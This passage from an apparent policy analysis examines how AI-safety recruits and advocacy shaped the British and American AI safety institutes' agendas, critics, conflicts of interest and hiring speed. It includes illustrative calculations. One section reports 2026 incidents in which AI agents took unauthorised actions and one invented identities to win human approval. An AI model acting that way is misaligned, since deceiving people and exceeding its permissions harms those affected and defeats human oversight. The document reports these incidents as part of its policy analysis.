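When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024, the government had already defined much of his job. His seniority should otherwise have made the institute the easiest place for an alignment researcher to set the agenda. President Biden's executive order directed the administration's attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, and the Commerce Department described Christiano's tests as mainly concerning national security. Of the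 abilities the institute tested in OpenAI's o1, only software and AI development has much to do with loss of control, since a model that can do AI research might help build more powerful systems.

The institute's mandate also changed when it was renamed in June 2025. The main addition was assessing foreign models and international competition, which alignment researchers had not been campaigning for. The institute now has a team working on the security of AI agents, but no public effort as large as AISI's alignment research.

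This comparison is evidence against the idea that recruits alone set the agenda. Christiano had stronger ties to alignment non-profits than any of AISI's research leaders, but his institute did less visible work on alignment. Part of the reason is its budget of $10 million a year, which can't fund many theorists, and it may also have done alignment work that it did not publish. Still, what the institute studied matches the president's order more closely than it matches Christiano's career.

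The safety community may have influenced the order itself. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that the think tank RAND "heavily shaped" the order, and cites Politico's reporting on RAND's ties to a movement that promotes fears of AI doom. RAND had received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A grant does not show that the donor chose the order's contents, and governments worried about nuclear and biological weapons long before effective altruism existed. But as in Britain, the community's influence on policy may have mattered more than the later hiring.

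### Institutes with few such recruits

If institutes studied loss of control because they hired from the safety community, those with few such recruits should mostly ignore it. The evidence loosely fits this. Singapore's published work concentrates on languages, Korea's institute announced early plans to work on deepfakes, and in April 2026 nobody at Japan's institute was testing for deliberate malfunctions. But these institutes were also smaller or had different mandates, and most had published few frontier tests of any kind. An institute is unlikely to test whether a model can escape from a network before testing whether it can attack one.

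The safety institutes of Canada and Australia help to pay for the Alignment Project, so a government can support research on loss of control without hiring many people from the field. However, they joined a programme that AISI had designed, and they might not have started one themselves.

### The critics of the agenda

Critics in 2023 said that effective altruists had diverted attention from harms AI was already causing. Byline Times, reporting the investigation by The Citizens, wrote that the taskforce put hypothetical dangers ahead of "real and present risks", and that this benefited technology companies that wanted people to overlook their current conduct. AlgorithmWatch, which works on the present effects of automated systems, makes a more moderate case in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating artificial general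 intelligence as the only subject. It argues that longtermism and effective altruism get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

The founding paper is the best evidence that the recruits' backgrounds didn't decide which risks were studied. DSIT published it in late 2023, when recruits from alignment groups made up the largest part of a small team, yet its plan included bias, discrimination and privacy. It named the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, among the bodies whose work it would build on. The taskforce had also brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project to develop social evaluations. The paper's list of subjects doesn't show how much staff time each received, so bias may have been only a minor concern in practice. But it was a minister who removed bias from the institute's work, more than a year later, and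 gave the time to work on crime.

That decision drew criticism from a different direction. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned", and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and to the wider use of frontier AI in defence, which it considers a security risk in itself. None of these complaints depends on effective altruism, and they fit much better with an agenda that ministers and security agencies control.

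In America, some of the criticism comes from people who want less testing. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the poll is very weak evidence of one donor's influence. Fortune quotes a reply defending "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

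### Conflicts of interest

Belief in a cause and a financial interest in a company create different problems, though the critics of 2023 tended to treat them as one. A tester who worries too much about AI may exaggerate a danger, while one who owns shares in a developer has a reason to overlook it. Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with financial interests.

The taskforce had several conflicts of interest to manage. Its first report named Christiano as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner, although he had co-founded the organisation that ran ARC Evals. Byline Times added that when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director. DSIT did not reply when the newspaper asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Citizens (2023) pointed out that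 Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had co-founded a company in which DeepMind's founders had invested.

The government responded with procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Hogarth had to identify and deal with any interests that might conflict with his duties, and he eventually sold his stake in Anthropic. All appointments had to follow the department's conflicts policy, and the usual rules on jobs after government service applied to people who left. The rules are reasonable, but DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked how they worked in practice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Christiano took any part in the decision to work with ARC Evals.

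The Alignment Project has since created a new conflict of interest. OpenAI has given it £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, while AISI tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI stated that its money would not influence which projects receive grants, and a separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers its contribution. The money also goes to outside researchers, so AISI does not need it to pay its own staff. But the fund would be smaller without OpenAI, and AISI's leaders might consider that before publishing a result that embarrasses the company. This conflict is more ordinary than a belief in effective altruism, and probably more important for an institute that judges companies' products.

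### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Loss of control became a practical concern in 2026, when developers disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, sometimes during tests and sometimes on other organisations' live computer systems. In one of AISI's own tests, an agent reportedly invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions. These incidents gave people without a background in alignment research reason to take the subject seriously. That November de Zoete and Burnikell, a former political adviser and a career civil servant, wrote to the prime minister, who, Reuters reported, used the institute's warning about human control of AI to argue for an international agreement.

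The incidents are good evidence that AISI was right to study loss of control early, but they do not show who put it on the agenda, since a minister, a security official or an alignment researcher could each have made a sound choice in 2023. They support the fear that agents will exceed their instructions or deceive people during a task, which is close to what the founding paper proposed to test for. They give less support to the much larger claim that people could be unable to stop a system, since AISI's researchers were able to end their test after about an hour.

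## How much time did the recruits save?

Even if ministers would have chosen the same subjects without them, the recruits may have let governments start testing sooner. The time they saved is a subtraction:

time saved = expected time to a milestone without the recruits − time the institute took with them

The British institute had been running for "almost 8 months" when Hogarth (2024) announced, in *Third progress report*, that pre-deployment testing had begun. He did not date the first test, so the institute may have taken a little less time than that to start. We can only guess how long it would have taken without the recruits, because nobody knows what the government would have done instead.

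### A worked example

Suppose that without the recruits there was a 50% chance of the government taking a route that needed 14 months, a 30% chance of one that needed 20 and a 20% chance of one that needed 30. These inputs are invented. The expected time is then:

0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 19 months

Subtracting the eight months that Britain took leaves a saving of 11 months.

The 11-month average is taken over three routes, with savings of 6, 12 and 22 months. The slowest route has only a 20% chance but contributes 4.4 of the 11 months. Two people who agree about the likely course of events can therefore disagree considerably about the average if one is more pessimistic about the worst case.

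A government that always took the fastest route would have needed 14 months, so the recruits would have saved it only six months. But governments consider more than speed, and the fastest testers might have been in an agency that could not publish its work or hire foreigners.

Trying two routes at once would also have shortened the delay. If the same percentages describe how long any single attempt might take, and two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one finishes within 14 months rises from 50% to 75%. The expected wait for the first success falls to 15.9 months, and the time saved by the recruits falls to about eight months. Real attempts would not have been independent, because both would have needed people who knew how to elicit a model's abilities.

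Some attempts fail completely. Hogg (2024), in *Italy’s AI watchdog hasn’t been able to hire*, reported that the Italian body had filled none of its four open positions. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, and the government takes 12 months to notice and start again. The expected time *E* then satisfies:

*E* = 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × (12 + *E*)

This gives about 20.3 months, so a modest risk of failure adds little if somebody notices the failure within a year, though it adds much more if ministers lose interest and never try again.

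### Which milestone, and which recruits?

The time saved also depends on what the government was trying to achieve. The table replaces the invented inputs with rough judgements about what laboratories, security agencies, universities and NIST could have done from mid-2023.

| Milestone | Months Britain took from June 2023 | Months without the recruits | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| first simple test of an unreleased model | 8 or fewer | 6–18 | 0–10 |
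| own cyber tests with agents | about 11 | 12 to more than 18 | 1 to more than 7 |
| own tests for loss of control | about 11 | more than 18 | more than 7 |
| findings that a developer acts on | no published date | no published date | unknown |

The 11 months end in May 2024, when AISI published results from its own tests. AISI may have had working tests earlier, in which case the savings in the middle two rows are slightly too low.

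The last milestone matters most, but there is no public record of when a developer first changed something because of an AISI finding. OpenAI had the institutes' results on o1 before it released the model in December 2024, 18 months after the taskforce began. The US nuclear security agency's work with Anthropic led to a classifier in August 2025, 26 months after the taskforce began, and the government side had no known recruits from the safety community. So the recruits may have saved no time on nuclear risks.

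These estimates also assume that every recruit with a tie to the safety community was unavailable. Under the narrow definition, which covers only people from alignment non-profits, the government would have kept AISI's civil servants, its contractors and all six of its early research leaders. It could still have used ARC Evals as a partner. In that case, the most likely alternative was the same taskforce with some different staff, not a new programme at a laboratory or university.

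Hiring rates give a rough idea of the delay in that case. The institute took on 23 technical researchers in eight months, or about three a month. If eight of them had been unavailable (an invented number), it would have needed a little under three months to find eight more at the same pace. It would have taken longer if those eight were the ones who knew how to build agents, because their replacements would have had to learn. With a few months added for that, a delay of three to six months seems more plausible than 11 for the narrow group. The delay would have been longer still if people from company safety teams and academic alignment groups had also been unavailable, since many of the experienced people outside the non-profits worked there.

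### How fast have other government teams grown?

Britain launched another AI team, the Incubator for AI, in November 2023 to build tools for civil servants. According to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, it began with 30 technical experts under Laura Gilbert, the head of data science at 10 Downing Street. Ministers announced 40 more posts the following February. *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff* (Trendall, 2024) reports that the team had 43 of its planned 70 staff by September. It later grew to about 60, most of them from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page.

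The incubator recruited dozens of AI engineers even though it had no mission to prevent catastrophe, but this took longer than ministers had hoped. Pay may explain part of the delay. Fudzilla put the incubator's average salary in 2024–25 at £67,300. That is close to the bottom of AISI's current technical pay range.

The Vaccine Taskforce was much faster. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), it was set up because ministers feared that the civil service lacked the necessary knowledge, and it had an outside chair who reported to the prime minister. Within eight months it had about 202 full-time-equivalent staff, roughly 80 of them from outside the civil service. The business department cut the time for approving large investments from four weeks to between seven and nine days.

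How quickly the Vaccine Taskforce achieved its first success also depends on which milestone is used. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* dates the deal for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine to 17 May 2020, about six weeks after the taskforce began. But the two sides did not sign the supply agreement until 28 August, nearly five months after the taskforce began.

American digital teams grew quickly too. The US Digital Service (USDS), which brings technologists into government for short periods, began with plans for three projects, according to its *2016 Report to Congress*. Powner (2016), in *Digital Service Programs*, told Congress that USDS had helped with 13 projects at 11 agencies in its first year. USDS and a sister team, 18F, hired most of their staff under special rules that avoided the usual competitive examination, typically for terms of up to two years. The service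 lasted despite these short terms, and USDS later counted more than 700 specialists hired, with 230 still serving.

The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) started more slowly. It opened in June 2018, got its first confirmed director in January 2019 and received its full funding that March, according to JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation*. The Department of Homeland Security began hiring for its AI Corps in February 2024 and aimed for 50 experts that year, according to Nextgov's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024). It had more than 3,000 applications, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024), but only 10 recruits by late June.

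| Team | Start | Staff | Average growth per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, technical researchers | June 2023 | 23 after 8 months | 3 | Hogarth |
| Incubator for AI | November 2023 | 30 at first, 43 after 10 months | 1 after the start | Trendall |
| Homeland Security AI Corps | February 2024 | 10 after 4–5 months | 2 | Axios |
| JAIC | June 2018 | 30 after 6 months, 143 after 18 | 5, then 9 | JAIC |
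| US Digital Service | August 2014 | 98 after 15 months | 7 | Powner |
| 18F | March 2014 | 173 after 24 months | 7 | Powner |
| Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | 202 after 8 months | 25 | National Audit Office |

AISI's growth looks ordinary compared with that of these teams. The comparison is unfair to AISI in one respect, because the larger totals include designers, officials and, at the US Digital Service, 39 consultants who worked intermittently. But governments have repeatedly assembled 30 or more people within about six months when a president, prime minister or defence secretary wanted them to. Much of that speed came from special hiring rules and quick approvals, which ministers could also have offered to a testing team recruited from outside the AI safety community.

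However, a government can hire a team faster than the team can learn a new skill. JAIC's testing staff were still laying "the framework for future AI initiatives" in spring 2020, about 21 months after the centre opened. Testing was only one of the centre's jobs, so a dedicated team might not have needed that long. But JAIC's experience suggests that if the recruits gave AISI an unusual advantage, it was what they already knew rather than how quickly they filled the posts.

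Merging existing teams is quicker still. In 2022 the Pentagon combined JAIC with three other digital and data bodies, and Defense News (2022) reported that the new office was fully operational in June, four months after it opened. The British government could have similarly merged teams of researchers from GCHQ, the defence laboratories and the Turing Institute, but they lacked practice with frontier models.

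These cases probably make governments look faster than they are, because teams that succeed leave better records. The European AI Office, for example, struggled to fill senior posts, including the head of its safety unit, though it hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. One of the office's safety recruits came from AISI, so Britain's early start also helped staff the later European office.

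### What would the recruits have done otherwise?

A researcher who did not join the government might instead have stayed at an alignment organisation and written tests that officials could use, which would have shortened the wait anyway. In the worked example, if outside tests cut the expected time without the recruits from 19 months to 15, the recruits' saving falls from 11 months to seven.

This is realistic because AISI already relied on partner organisations for some of its tests. Researchers at such a group could have served several governments at once, while an official in London worked mainly for one.

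Outside tests had limits, though, because somebody in government still had to run them on secret models and tell ministers what the results meant. A company's own safety team is also an awkward substitute. According to Time magazine's account of the institute (reproduced by DiscountMags), such tests had previously been possible only inside the companies, which had a market incentive to continue whatever the tests showed. That overlooks ARC Evals, although it tested unreleased models only when a company let it.

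Irving thought that more safety researchers should leave companies for work close to policy, as he had, but that it would be bad if all of them did. If he was right, his move was a net gain for safety, though it came too late to speed up the first tests. Jade Leung, who left OpenAI in October 2023, is a better example of an early recruit. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Jade Leung* that she took a big pay cut. Her old salary shows that OpenAI valued her work highly, but not whether governments could have used the results.

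The calculation is different for an ordinary software engineer. If she had stayed at a bank, her work there would have been of no use to the government, but she would also have been the easiest recruit to replace. The recruits with the rarest skills were the most likely to have produced something useful elsewhere, so hiring them saved less time than their scarcity suggests.

### Did an earlier start matter in 2024?

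An 11-month delay would have moved Britain's first pre-deployment test from February 2024 to January 2025. AISI would have missed the model it tested early in 2024, which the chancellor mentioned in his Budget without naming it. By September it had completed two pre-release tests, including one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung*. It would have missed both of those, as well as o1.

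The immediate loss would probably have been small. Public models still struggled in some areas when AISI tested them in April 2024, and other researchers could have found the basic jailbreaks that worked on them. No published account shows that a British test in 2024 delayed a release or prevented an attack.

Practice may have been worth more than the results. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute had spent more than two years negotiating access, building ranges and recording how models improved. An institute 11 months behind would have entered that month with the experience AISI had in May 2025. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated that February, 11 months is a fivefold difference:

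2^(11 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5

In practice the gap would have narrowed, because latecomers can copy methods and hire experienced people. But if Britain had also started late, there would have been less to copy, and other governments would probably have waited longer for tools such as Inspect. A month saved in 2023 was therefore worth more than the modest risks of the 2024 models suggest, as long as the institute kept its lead until more dangerous models arrived.

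### Did the safety community also create the demand?

All of these estimates count from when ministers had already decided to build a testing team. That decision can take longer than the hiring. A Pentagon advisory board recommended a central AI organisation in October 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*, but the department did not create JAIC until 20 months later. JAIC then took six months to bring in its first 30 people. If the safety community persuaded British ministers to act even a year sooner than they otherwise would have, its advocacy may have saved more time than its recruits did.

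The evidence for that is thin. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) begins with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visiting Rishi Sunak in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The meeting may have raised the subject's priority, but it cannot explain the original £100 million, which the government had announced in April. ChatGPT's sudden success gave ministers a reason to want experts whether or not anybody from the safety community lobbied them. But ministers could want AI experts without wanting people who could test for catastrophic risks, and the safety community had argued for years that such risks were real.

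The recruits also helped create demand for more staff. Hogarth wrote that the taskforce's demonstrations at Bletchley were meant to show that the government could build the technical capability to evaluate AI systems. Alignment organisations supplied several of the demonstrations. Sunak and his technology secretary then decided to put the taskforce on a longer-term basis and expand its mission. Without those researchers and partners, the taskforce might have had less to show in November 2023, and ministers might have given it less money or a narrower job.

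To see the problem for the estimate, suppose that without the advocacy the mandate would have come 12 months later. Keeping the other invented numbers, the time from June 2023 to a first test would be:

| | With the recruits | Without the recruits |
|---|---|---|
| With the advocacy | 8 months (observed) | 19 months |
| Without the advocacy | 20 months | 31 months |

Only one of these four cases happened. The figure of 31 months is probably too high, because a team that started in mid-2024 could have learned from a year of other people's work on agents. The case with recruits but no advocacy is hard to imagine. Many recruits accepted low pay because they believed in the mission, and people who felt so strongly would probably have spoken up about it before the government offered them jobs.

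The top row is enough for a government that has already decided to test models, because whom it hires can't change how it reached that decision. A historian asking how much sooner testing happened because of the safety community needs all four cases. With these invented numbers, the recruits saved 11 months, and the community as a whole saved up to 23.
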